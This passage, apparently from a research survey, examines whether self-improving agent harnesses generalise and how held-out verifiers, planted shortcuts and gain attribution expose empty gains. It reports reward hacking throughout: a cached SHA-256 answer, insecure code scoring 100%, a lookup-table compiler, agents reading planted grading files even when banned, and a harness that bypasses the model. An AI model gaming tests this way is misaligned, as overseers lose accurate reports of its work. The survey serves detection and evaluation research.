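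Selecting tasks this way makes sense for comparing proposers, since a task that no harness can affect adds only noise. But a gain of 16.6 points on the 608 selected tasks doesn't predict the same gain on the benchmarks they came from. The selected tasks are also harder than the average candidate task, which leaves more room to improve. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, for example, the 12 harnesses averaged 44% on all candidates and 27% on the selected ones.

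The held-out tasks were not used in the loop, but they were selected partly because evolved harnesses had done well on them. Three of the four models that produced those harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, also competed as proposers and took the first three places. They may well be the best proposers, but the selection would also favor tasks that suit their style of editing. Only a new selection based on other models' harnesses could separate the two explanations.

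Both sets also come from the same five benchmarks, so an edit fitted to one benchmark's format, like the LiveMath shortcut, works on that benchmark's held-out tasks too. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness identified the type of task and gave separate instructions for the two office benchmarks. The agent had to track its evidence by file, page and spreadsheet cell for one, and create a document, reopen it and inspect how it looked for the other. Those habits may be useful for any office work, but the held-out score can't show that because it includes no third office benchmark.

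A further experiment repeated the evolution with other executors. The overall average rose every time, but one pairing did much worse on general tasks. With GLM-5.2 as executor and Qwen3.7-Max as proposer, the overall average rose from 38.0 to 42.7 while the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, a loss of 17 tasks out of 64.

### New games with new rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games on a colored grid. The agent gets no instructions and must work out by experiment what its actions do and how to win. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finishing levels and using few actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the credit for that level. Because each game has its own rules, this is a hard test of whether a harness learned anything general.

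Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write a harness from scratch, play five development games with it, and revise it twice using records of the games. They held out another 20 games. They repeated this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, giving 27 runs with three harness versions each. They then evaluated all 81 versions on all 25 games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

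After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 on the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the held-out gain is −1.44 to 7.35, which includes both no benefit and a useful one. With 27 lines of development, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more.

The gap of 5.62 points has an interval of 1.78 to 9.77, which excludes zero. The study always took the second revision, whatever its score, so the gap doesn't come from luck in choosing the best of several versions. A difference in difficulty doesn't explain it either, because the two sets of games were about equally hard for the initial harnesses, which averaged 26.1 on one and 24.5 on the other.

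The remaining explanations are overfitting to the five development games and a chance difference between the games. Lehmann and Vahdati computed their interval by resampling the lines of development while keeping the games fixed, so it leaves out variation between games. In their results for individual games, the average change ranged from a gain of 20.4 points to a loss of 15.0. With only five development games, this variation gives the gap a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the gap is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Removing one development game shrinks the gap to 3.0 points. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but a different choice of five games might have produced a much smaller gap.

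Individual lines of development varied widely around the average. Fifteen improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse. Three lines that all used GPT-5.6 Sol with the same settings changed by +33.2, −15.2 and −10.7 points. Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the evaluations for the first two and again found a large gain (30.8 points on average) and a large loss (16.6), so the difference comes from the harnesses, not lucky runs. If searches on *Evo-Bench* vary anywhere near as much, one search per proposer is weak evidence of which model is the better proposer.

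In the line that gained, three development games had reached the harness's own limit of 100 decisions. The second revision raised the limit to 120, recorded the shapes of objects and kept notes on completed levels, and the held-out score rose from 29.2 to 53.6. In a line with GPT-5.6 Sol at higher reasoning effort, the first revision replaced the running conversation with independent calls and a short notebook. Two revisions cut the cost per game by more than three quarters, but the held-out score halved, from 44.0 to 22.0. The development score also fell, from 37.1 to 31.7, so a loop that compared versions would have detected a decline.

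### How far an improvement carries

Held-out tasks vary in how closely they resemble the search tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one harness at several levels of similarity. In each of the paper's 36 tasks, an agent works for several hours to improve a technical product, such as a piece of software or a trained model, and the result is scored between 0 and 1. Claude Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving the Claude Code harness for the model LongCat-2.0, using three tasks from a family of 15 called System Optimization. Opus could change only the harness's standing instructions and some small scripts that run automatically.

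The average score rose by 0.12 on the three search tasks. It rose by 0.06 on the other tasks in the family, or by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 was the executor. There was no clear gain on unrelated families. This is consistent with about half of the improvement being specific to the three tasks and the rest to the family. The 0.03 gain needs caution because moving GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to two other standard harnesses, without any evolution, raised its average over all 36 tasks by 0.019 and 0.014.

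How much an update helps also depends on the executor. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, paired seven proposers with six executors on three benchmarks. They used a stream of tasks instead of a fixed test set. The executor attempts each batch in the current harness, and those scores count toward the result. The proposer learns from the records only afterward, so every scored task is new to the harness. The average over the stream probably understates what the final harness can do, since it includes early tasks that the executor attempted before the harness had changed much.

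On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the gains depended heavily on the executor:

| Executor | Starting pass rate | Gain with its best proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points |

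These gains are somewhat too high, because each is the best result from three proposers. If the three were equally good and each result had a chance error of 2 points, the best would look 1.7 points better than it is, on average. That hardly affects a gain of 19 points, but it could account for most of a gain of 2.6.

The strong executors had less left to fix, while the weakest had plenty of room to improve but gained little because it made poor use of what the proposer wrote. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B opened at least one of the written procedures in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. When it opened one, it followed the guidance 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

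The choice of proposer made much less difference. Averaged over three executors, the best and worst of the seven proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the small Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Opus. On *Evo-Bench*, gains ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points depending on the proposer. One likely reason is that *Evo-Bench* let the proposer rewrite the harness's code and build new tools, which gives proposers that are better at programming more of an advantage. Lin and colleagues allowed changes to written procedures and, on one benchmark, to prompts and memory, but kept the tools fixed.

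### When to open the test set

Measuring a held-out gain requires scoring only the starting harness and the final harness on the test set. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the proposer edit and evaluate harnesses within a fixed budget, then submit one candidate, which is scored by its gain over the starting harness on a held-out set. The same group's earlier system, *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), supports this kind of procedure by saving a snapshot of each version, controlling how much evaluation the proposer can use, and recording what the agent did. The evaluator needs the snapshots to know exactly which version produced the final score.

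The timing of the choice of analysis matters even if no test result ever reaches the loop. Lehmann and Vahdati scored every version on the held-out games. Their main comparison was not registered in advance, but it compares the first version with the last in every line of development, so it does not select versions by score. They later tried keeping whichever of the three versions in each line scored best on the development games. This raised the held-out gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68) and reduced the number of lines that got worse from 12 to 5. The rule is sensible and uses only development scores, but it first appears in their records three days after they had tabulated most of the held-out results. They acknowledge this and rightly call for a fresh test.

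Separate test sets have also grown. *HarnessFlow* (2026) divides each of six benchmarks once, into about 100 tasks for the search and about 200 for the final test, roughly six times as many test tasks as Wang and colleagues had. But if two harnesses get different results on a fifth of the tasks, a single run on 200 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more.

### Why the results differ

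| | Search set | Budget | Held-out set | Starting score on held-out set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 45 tasks | 5 versions | 34 tasks | 63.2 | 0.0 |
| *Evo-Bench* | 160 tasks | up to 20 rounds | 448 tasks | 29.7 | 6.2 to 16.6 |
| Lehmann and Vahdati | 5 games | 2 revisions | 20 games | 24.5 | 2.8 |

A low starting score leaves more room to improve, but much of that improvement may be impossible with any harness. Harnesses built by people give a rough idea of how much is possible. On *Evo-Bench*, they beat the starting harness by 35.0 points on search tasks and 5.5 on office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 32.8 points on search tasks and 3.2 on office tasks. Its small office gain doesn't mean that office improvements failed to carry over to new tasks, since skilled engineers didn't gain much more.

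This also makes the flat result on Terminal-Bench less surprising. Wang and colleagues used strong executors that already passed most of the tasks with a bare command line. In Lin and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, executors with starting rates of 66% to 74% gained less than 3 points. A gain that small would have been undetectable on 34 tasks, so the two results are compatible.

Room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because ARC-AGI-3 has plenty of it. Claude Opus 5 at its higher effort setting averaged 40.0 on the held-out games after two revisions, while a harness developed under human direction reached 100 on the same games with the same model. The developers of that harness had used all 25 games to choose among designs, so its score shows what is possible on those games but doesn't measure how well the harness carries over to new ones. Gains seem to depend on whether many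 tasks share the same deficiency. Adding a missing web-search tool takes one edit and helps with nearly every search question, whereas knowing how one game works is of little use in the next.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They let agents rewrite their harness while playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, with a separate harness for each game. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5. Much of the benefit came from small tools that agents wrote for the game they were playing, for example to compare two screens. The experiment did not test transfer, but it suggests that the useful changes were often specific to a game.

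The studies also differ in the amount of feedback, the number of rounds and the models, and none varied these one at a time. A direct test would be to repeat *Evo-Bench* with a web-search tool already in the starting harness. If the explanation above is right, most of the 16.6 points should disappear. *HarnessOpt-Bench* offers some support for that explanation, since its gains depended on the task and the strength of the starting harness.

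None of these comparisons rules out reward hacking, because each grades the new tasks with the same kind of check as the old ones. Li and colleagues found a clear case in a related experiment, in which a model wrote down lessons from one solved task and used them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a technique it called "semantic mocking" from the first task. The second task was to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. The model computed the fingerprint during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored answer once timing began. Its best score in three runs rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster.

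## A second check hidden from the loop

New tasks would not have exposed Gemini's stored SHA-256 answer, because the same faulty timing test would have graded them too. To catch a gain like that, an evaluator has to grade the same kind of work again with a held-out verifier that is stricter or closer to real use (the right-hand column of the earlier two-by-two table).

Few researchers have done this with a loop that edits a harness. In most of the experiments below, the loop rewrote a program instead. These experiments show how optimizing against a visible check goes wrong, but their rates of reward hacking don't carry over directly to harnesses. A trick that passes one task's tests without solving the task can raise a program's score to 100%, whereas a harness edit has to work on many tasks before it changes the score much.

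### Why its errors must differ

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has visible and hidden tests for each of 30 programming tasks. In each task, an agent writes a large program from a written specification. For a database, the visible tests check one feature at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping the results. The hidden tests combine several features in one query, as a real user would. They require nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets. Without those two conditions, a program might fail the hidden tests only because they test a different task.

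A second check is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the training verifier. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct and $h$ the share that are wrong but accepted by the training verifier. The hidden check also accepts a share $c$ of those wrong attempts, and it rejects a share $a$ of the correct ones. If the two checks otherwise agree, and $a$ and $c$ are the same for both harnesses, then

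$$\text{gap} = (1-c)\,\Delta h + a\,\Delta p$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change from the starting harness to the evolved one. Suppose a loop adds 10 points of false passes. With $c = 0.2$ they produce a gap of 8 points, but with $c = 0.9$ the gap is only 1 point. A hidden test that reuses the visible test's inputs will have a $c$ close to 1. The second term is a false alarm. If the hidden check rejects a tenth of all correct work, a real improvement of 20 points produces a gap of 2 points with no reward hacking at all.

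Automatically written verifiers could be useful second checks for this reason. *Veritas* compared them with the official verifiers on Terminal-Bench and found that the generated ones mainly rejected correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. Pairing the two should give a low $c$ but a higher $a$. Generated verifiers can also fail to run. The system with the most accurate verifiers in that comparison gave no verdict on a third of the candidates, and counting those as failures would itself create a gap.

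### A perfect score for insecure code

Yu and colleagues report the clearest failure in a harness loop. They evolved harnesses on SecRepoBench, where the agent must fill in missing code in a real C or C++ project without leaving in a known security flaw. Unit tests check whether the code works, and a proof-of-concept exploit, which attacks the flaw, checks whether it is secure. On the 30 search tasks, the original harness produced working code 66.7% of the time, secure code 56.7% of the time, and code that was both 46.7% of the time.

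In one variant of the loop, the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any new harness whose rate of working code did not fall. This variant scored 100% for working code, secure code and both together. Yu and colleagues inspected the recorded attempts and found that the code was not secure.

The loop had not altered the grader. Every evaluation ran in an isolated container without network access, and the system restored the scoring files after each round of edits. Both scores came from running the code, so they didn't depend on a lenient model's judgment. The rise from 14 tasks to all 30 is also too large to be luck.

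Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule because it relied on scores from the tasks the proposer was working on. But their successful variants also chose harnesses by search-set scores. The nearest comparison is a variant with the same kinds of edits but their usual feedback and acceptance rule, which reached 66.7% for both together. Both the feedback and the rule changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The raw error output seems the likelier source of the false security score, since the acceptance rule rewarded only working code, not apparent security.

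The only evidence for this case is inspection. Yu and colleagues report neither a held-out score for the variant nor the number of insecure solutions among the 30. Rerunning the same exploits would have produced the same perfect score, so a useful hidden check would attack the same flaws with different exploits.

Another loop in the experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine, had a failure that did show up on new tasks. It raised the security rate by 20 points on the search set, but not at all on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash. Some of its harnesses treated every flaw as one particular kind, which was correct often enough on the search set for the loop to accept them.

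### Loops that improve a program

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, counted how often an agent's visible score rose without a real improvement in its code. The study's loops changed only the solution, which is a GPU kernel in KernelBench (a small program for a graphics chip that should run as fast as possible) and an optimization algorithm in ALE-Bench. Three models in five agent configurations produced thousands of recorded runs. The agents could see their results on a public set of evaluations, and the researchers also graded the code on a held-back set.

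In 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimizations, the public score improved but the hidden score did not. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its criterion also covers overfitting and luck. A kernel that happened to run on a quiet machine could show a gain in the public evaluation but not in the hidden one. Longer searches produce more versions, which makes a lucky score more likely, so some of the increase between 10 and 100 steps may come from selection alone. The percentages also count every case equally, regardless of its size.

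The researchers tried having the agent criticize its own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the public score. This lowered the rate by 17 to 19 points in some kernel experiments. It had no consistent effect on the algorithms, and in some settings the rate went up.

*SpecBench*, which also changes only a solution, describes the empty gains in more detail. Its tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. An outer loop prompts a coding agent for successive versions of the program and uses the visible test results to guide the search. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the final program's visible pass rate minus its hidden pass rate. Because the agent starts from empty stubs, this gap should be close to the difference between the visible and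 hidden gains.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible score under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, and extra search steps did not reliably close them. The gap never exceeded 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines but reached 100 on programs over 25,000 lines. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

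Three of the programs show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Earlier C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

The lookup program is just a table of the outputs that the visible tests expect, with no compiler in it. The search had already found a real, half-working compiler but discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. A harness loop that keeps the best-scoring version can do the same.

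Such deliberate exploits were rare. The database was more typical. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, though they acknowledge that this agent was not cheating on purpose. Some gap would appear even without shortcuts. If each feature works 97% of the time and a hidden test needs three of them, a program without shortcuts passes about 91% of the hidden tests. That is a gap of 6 points, far less than the 65 here.

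The right remedy depends on what causes the gap. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the hidden set unchanged. The gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, apparently because the agent could fix the problem once it saw it. For the C compiler, the added tests increased the gap by 25 points.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar pair of checks on a loop that does rewrite the harness. The loop selected harnesses by a numerical grade. The researchers then gave the resulting agents kernel tasks from KernelBench, a kind of work not used in the selection, and measured how often they reward hacked. The rate fell with successive harnesses, so selecting on a score doesn't always make an agent more inclined to cheat, at least on other work. But the result comes from a single lineage of harnesses,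 and the researchers could not tell which edits were responsible. It also doesn't show whether the gains on the selection tasks were real.

### When the agent writes its own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model spent ten rounds rewriting both a program that plays an Atari video game and the tests that judged the program. The loop therefore changed a solution and its training verifier, but not a harness. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the agent's own test results and a hidden evaluation the *verifier–deployment gap*.

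The hidden evaluation ran each final program through 30 complete games under altered conditions. For example, the game sometimes repeated the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. Seven models each produced programs for five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's programs all got perfect scores on its own tests, but in the hidden evaluation its Seaquest program scored zero and its Pong program got the lowest possible score.

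The altered conditions probably explain part of the gap, because a program can play the ordinary game well and still fail when its moves don't always register. They are unlikely to explain so many scores below random play. Some programs had never learned to play, and their tests were too easy to show it. Others had learned something useful and lost it in a later edit, while the tests kept passing.

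Asking the agent to test itself more carefully helped little. On the game Breakout, Guo and colleagues required in one condition that changes only strengthen the tests, and in another that the program beat a trivial baseline. Each rule led to worse final scores than no rule at all for four of six models. They also give a general reason why self-testing has limits. For any rule that accepts or rejects edits using only what the agent can see, let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting a harmless edit and $\beta$ the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

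$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - TV$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how different the visible evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for fully distinguishable. If it is 0.2, at least one of the two error rates is 40% or more, however clever the rule.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit that compares each new program with the current one and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the agent. Because these verdicts steer the loop, the audit is not a held-out verifier as this report uses the term, but the final evaluation still is. On Breakout, the audit raised the final average score of all six models, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the agent could also see the audit's numerical scores, five of the six models scored lower than with the verdict alone, and the sixth scored the same. These averages come from three runs whose results varied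 widely.

Much of the benefit came from letting the loop keep an older version. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of attempts, the average score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the loop could keep the older version based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden audit.

### Planting shortcuts and counting their use

A drop in score on a hidden check doesn't identify which attempts cheated. Another approach is to plant a shortcut in the task and automatically record whether the agent takes it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did this for all 89 tasks of a corrected edition of Terminal-Bench. They put the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder that the agent could open, and a monitor logged every access. They tested five fixed agents, so no loop changed a harness or a solution.

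Five versions of the instructions gave more and more information about the shortcut. Agents used it in 359 of 2,183 completed runs, or 16.4%. The table gives the rates for three of the five versions.

| Agent's model | No warning | General warning not to exploit flaws | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
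| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because some agents may have thought they were allowed to read the reference solutions and grading tests. A note in the folder describes these files but does not forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read them. The general warning is the fairer test because it matches the usual situation, in which developers can ask an agent not to cheat but don't know which flaws exist.

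The monitor records only the planted shortcuts, so the rates are a lower bound on all reward hacking. They also do little to predict how often a model cheats in other ways. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks of reward hacking. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one, which asks for code that passes contradictory tests, and on no more than 2% in the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated the most on the planted shortcuts and the least on the contradictory tests.

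*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the earlier work that introduced the method, planted shortcuts in text games and found an average hacking rate of 17.2% across twelve models. In one experiment, three models each played ten games of Wordle in a row with the full conversation kept, and a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again. A shortcut could spread to later tasks in the same way if a harness saves notes from past attempts, although the experiment did not test saved notes.

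An evaluator could apply this method to a harness loop by running the starting and evolved harnesses on the same planted tasks and comparing the rates. With one run on each of 89 tasks and a rate near 30%, the comparison would reliably detect only changes of about 19 percentage points or more, if the two sets of results were independent.

### How many tasks can be passed without doing the work

Planted shortcuts measure how often agents cheat when they can, but existing benchmarks also contain many accidental shortcuts. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told three models to pass each task's tests without solving the task as intended, and did not show them the tests. A language model then judged the 4,848 attempts that passed and classed 75% of them as cheating.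 The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with such an attempt by hand and found no false positives. In all, 323 tasks (16%) could be passed without doing the work.

Related papers by overlapping groups of researchers give different counts. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) notes that some of the benchmarks share tasks, which leaves 1,860 distinct tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) reports the highest numbers.

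| | Tasks audited | Passable without doing the work | Of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 14 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 |

All three papers report the same total of 3,632 cheating attempts. Zhong and Zeng also agree on the number of vulnerable tasks in the largest benchmark, so they disagree only about how many tasks from the Terminal-Bench family to count. For Terminal-Bench 2, their figures are 15% and 53%.

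Even the lower figure matters for harness loops. AHE's improvement on that benchmark amounts to six or seven tasks, fewer than the 13 that models could pass by cheating. AHE's agent may not have cheated, since the audit's models were told to look for shortcuts and ordinary agents may never try, but the official tests alone can't rule it out. The audit involved no self-improvement loop, but it showed how much room the verifiers leave for a loop to exploit them.

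### The hidden check has flaws too

An obvious objection is that the second check is also an imperfect verifier. Zeng and colleagues' attempt to repair the faulty tests gives an idea of how imperfect it is. They moved grading to a separate environment that receives only the agent's finished files. Then one agent repeatedly attacked the tests while a second agent, running on the same model, repaired them. After each repair, the tests still had to accept legitimate solutions.

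Claude Opus 5, instructed to cheat, succeeded in 69.9% of attempts on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks before the repairs and 12.1% after them. When it could read the repaired tests, it succeeded in 63.1%. A hidden check of this quality therefore gives useful protection only while its contents stay hidden.

Stricter tests can also fail honest work. With all the safeguards in place, the pass rate for honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%, but without any validation of the repairs it fell to 71.2%. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem on KernelBench, where each repair only had to accept one reference solution. The repaired tests blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the real exploits, and the mistake went undetected because the reference solution didn't load code that way.

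A hidden check can even rank the worse of two versions higher. In one of Guo and colleagues' Breakout runs, an edit raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the loop kept the worse program.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in programming, reports that a language model reading the attempts was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and that hidden tests improved detection only minimally. This is a good reason not to use hidden tests to identify cheating, since attempts with honest mistakes fail them too. But to measure how much of a harness's gain is real, an evaluator needs to know whether the work is correct, whatever the reason for a failure.

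The flaws therefore limit what an evaluator can conclude from a gap, but the hidden check is still useful because the evaluator can read the attempts on which the two checks disagree and correct the count by hand. A benchmark of 89 tasks rarely produces too many to read. The evaluator also needs to read some of the attempts that both checks accept, because Yu and colleagues' insecure code passed every test they ran on it, and only inspection revealed that it was insecure.

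## Removing suspected shortcuts and measuring what remains

Reading an agent's attempts can reveal a suspicious rule in its harness, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on that rule. An evaluator can measure this by removing the rule's effect and running the tasks again. Two research groups built methods for doing so in autumn 2026. Ding and colleagues disable the rule in the harness, while Zhu and colleagues keep the harness unchanged and change the benchmark's format so that the rule stops helping.

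### Dividing a gain into three parts

The first method, Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA), compares four harnesses on the same tasks. Two of them already exist, the starting harness $H_0$ and the evolved harness $\hat{H}$. The evaluator builds the other two. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled. If $S(H)$ is the average score of harness $H$, then

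$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$

$$G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

$$O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})$$

$T$ is the gain from extra computation alone (test-time scaling). $O$ is what the evolved harness loses without its shortcuts, which Ding and colleagues call overfitting. $G$ is the remainder, which may be real improvement. The three terms are successive differences between the starting harness and the evolved one, so they always add up to the total gain, even if the labels are wrong.

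An AI agent follows written instructions for most of the work, and a person reviews two of its decisions. The agent first resamples the tasks to test whether the total gain is statistically significant, and stops if it isn't. To build $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, it compares how many model calls or tokens the two harnesses use per task. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many calls, the agent might run the starting harness ten times on each task and take a majority vote. If the evolved harness uses no more computation, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is $H_0$. The person checks the agent's choice of measure and how it matched the harnesses' computation.

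To build $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$, the agent searches the harness's code, prompts and run records for two kinds of rule. The first are rules that bypass the model or fix its answer in advance, such as a lookup table or a branch that reacts to particular wording. The second are rules that exploit the benchmark's construction, such as a threshold fitted to its statistics. The agent disables each rule with the smallest possible edit and leaves everything else unchanged. The person then reviews the evidence and the edits.

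On LiveMath, the multiple-choice mathematics benchmark with the recurring option that is always correct, Meta-Harness raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B by 51.4 points. The search set has 35 questions, so this is a gain of 18 correct answers. Disabling the harness's shortcuts removed 14 of them. The starting harness gained 2 correct answers when given extra computation. That leaves 2 of the 18, so the gain splits into 78% overfitting, 11% test-time scaling and 11% remainder. The significance test covers only the total gain. Two answers out of 35 could easily be chance, so the true remainder may well be zero.

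### Why the parts are only bounds

Ding and colleagues treat $O$ as a lower bound on overfitting and $G$ as an upper bound on real improvement. The agent can disable only the shortcuts it recognizes and can separate from the rest of the harness. Any other shortcuts stay in $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$, where they raise $G$ and lower $O$.

The argument assumes that disabling a rule damages nothing else and that the starting harness gets no more computation than it should. The results suggest that both assumptions can fail. With the smallest executor on LiveMath, the evolved harness gained 27 correct answers, and disabling the shortcuts reduced the number of correct answers by about 25. But only 21 of the questions contain the recurring option. The other losses may come from a second disabled rule, a side effect of the edit or chance. If they come from a side effect or chance, $O$ overstates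 the overfitting.

Computation was also hard to match exactly on CREATE, a benchmark that asks for many varied and valid answers to a creative task. AHE raised the average number of model calls per item from 1.04 to 2.46, while the matched starting harness made 3. On SWE-bench Verified, a small Qwen model's harness used 1.44 times as many calls as before. Ding and colleagues matched this by giving the starting harness three attempts instead of two and counting a task as solved if any attempt passed. Outside a benchmark, extra attempts raise the success rate that much only if someone can tell which one is right. In both cases $T$ may be too large, so $G$ may be too small to be a safe upper bound.

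Ding and colleagues limit each published share to between 0% and 100%, which hides negative remainders. With Qwen3.6-35B on CREATE, the starting harness with extra computation beat the evolved harness, so the remainder was negative, but the published split is 100% test-time scaling and 0% remainder.

### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 settings, each a combination of a benchmark, an executor and a system that evolves the harness. They used 11 executors and three systems: Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only a written skill. The search-set gain was significant in 21 settings. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%, leaving 32% that neither accounted for. Together, overfitting and test-time scaling made up more than half of the gain in 14 settings.

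These averages conceal large differences between the benchmarks, as the following averages of the published splits show:

| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

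ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings. If every benchmark counted equally, the average share of overfitting would fall from 54% to 44%, and the share of test-time scaling would rise to 22%. The 54% figure therefore reflects the choice of benchmarks as much as it reflects harness evolution.

The CREATE results follow from the benchmark's scoring, which gives higher scores to larger pools of valid and varied answers. Meta-Harness's version for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 calls per item, and extra computation alone reproduced 49% of its gain. SkillOpt can't add calls, and neither of its two CREATE runs produced a significant gain. Wang and colleagues also compare harness evolution with test-time scaling on an equal budget.

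*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) independently supports the account of LiveMath. It tests written procedures that a system called Trace2Skill derives from records of past attempts. The procedures raised a Qwen model's score from about 35% to between 53% and 58%, but the effect reversed between questions with the recurring option and those without it. The paper concludes that the procedures capture a narrow rule for choosing answers and that the higher score should not count as a general gain in mathematical ability.

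#### A harness that stopped using the model

The most extreme case comes from ALFWorld, where an agent might have to heat a tomato and put it on a table. Meta-Harness evolved a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that had completed none of the 50 search games. The harness grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and completed all 50 games without ever calling the model.

The code contains a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object. It identifies the chore from the fixed wording of the task and follows a recipe that uses the microwave for heating, the fridge for cooling and the sink for cleaning. HDA attributes the whole gain to overfitting.

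Held-out tasks did not expose this. The harness still completed 93.3% of 120 new games, even though Ding and colleagues had kept several types of chore and one kind of room out of the search set. They suspect that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote prior knowledge of the benchmark into the code. The score validly measures how well the program plays ALFWorld, but it is not evidence that Qwen3.5-0.8B became a better agent.

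#### A large remainder that did not carry over

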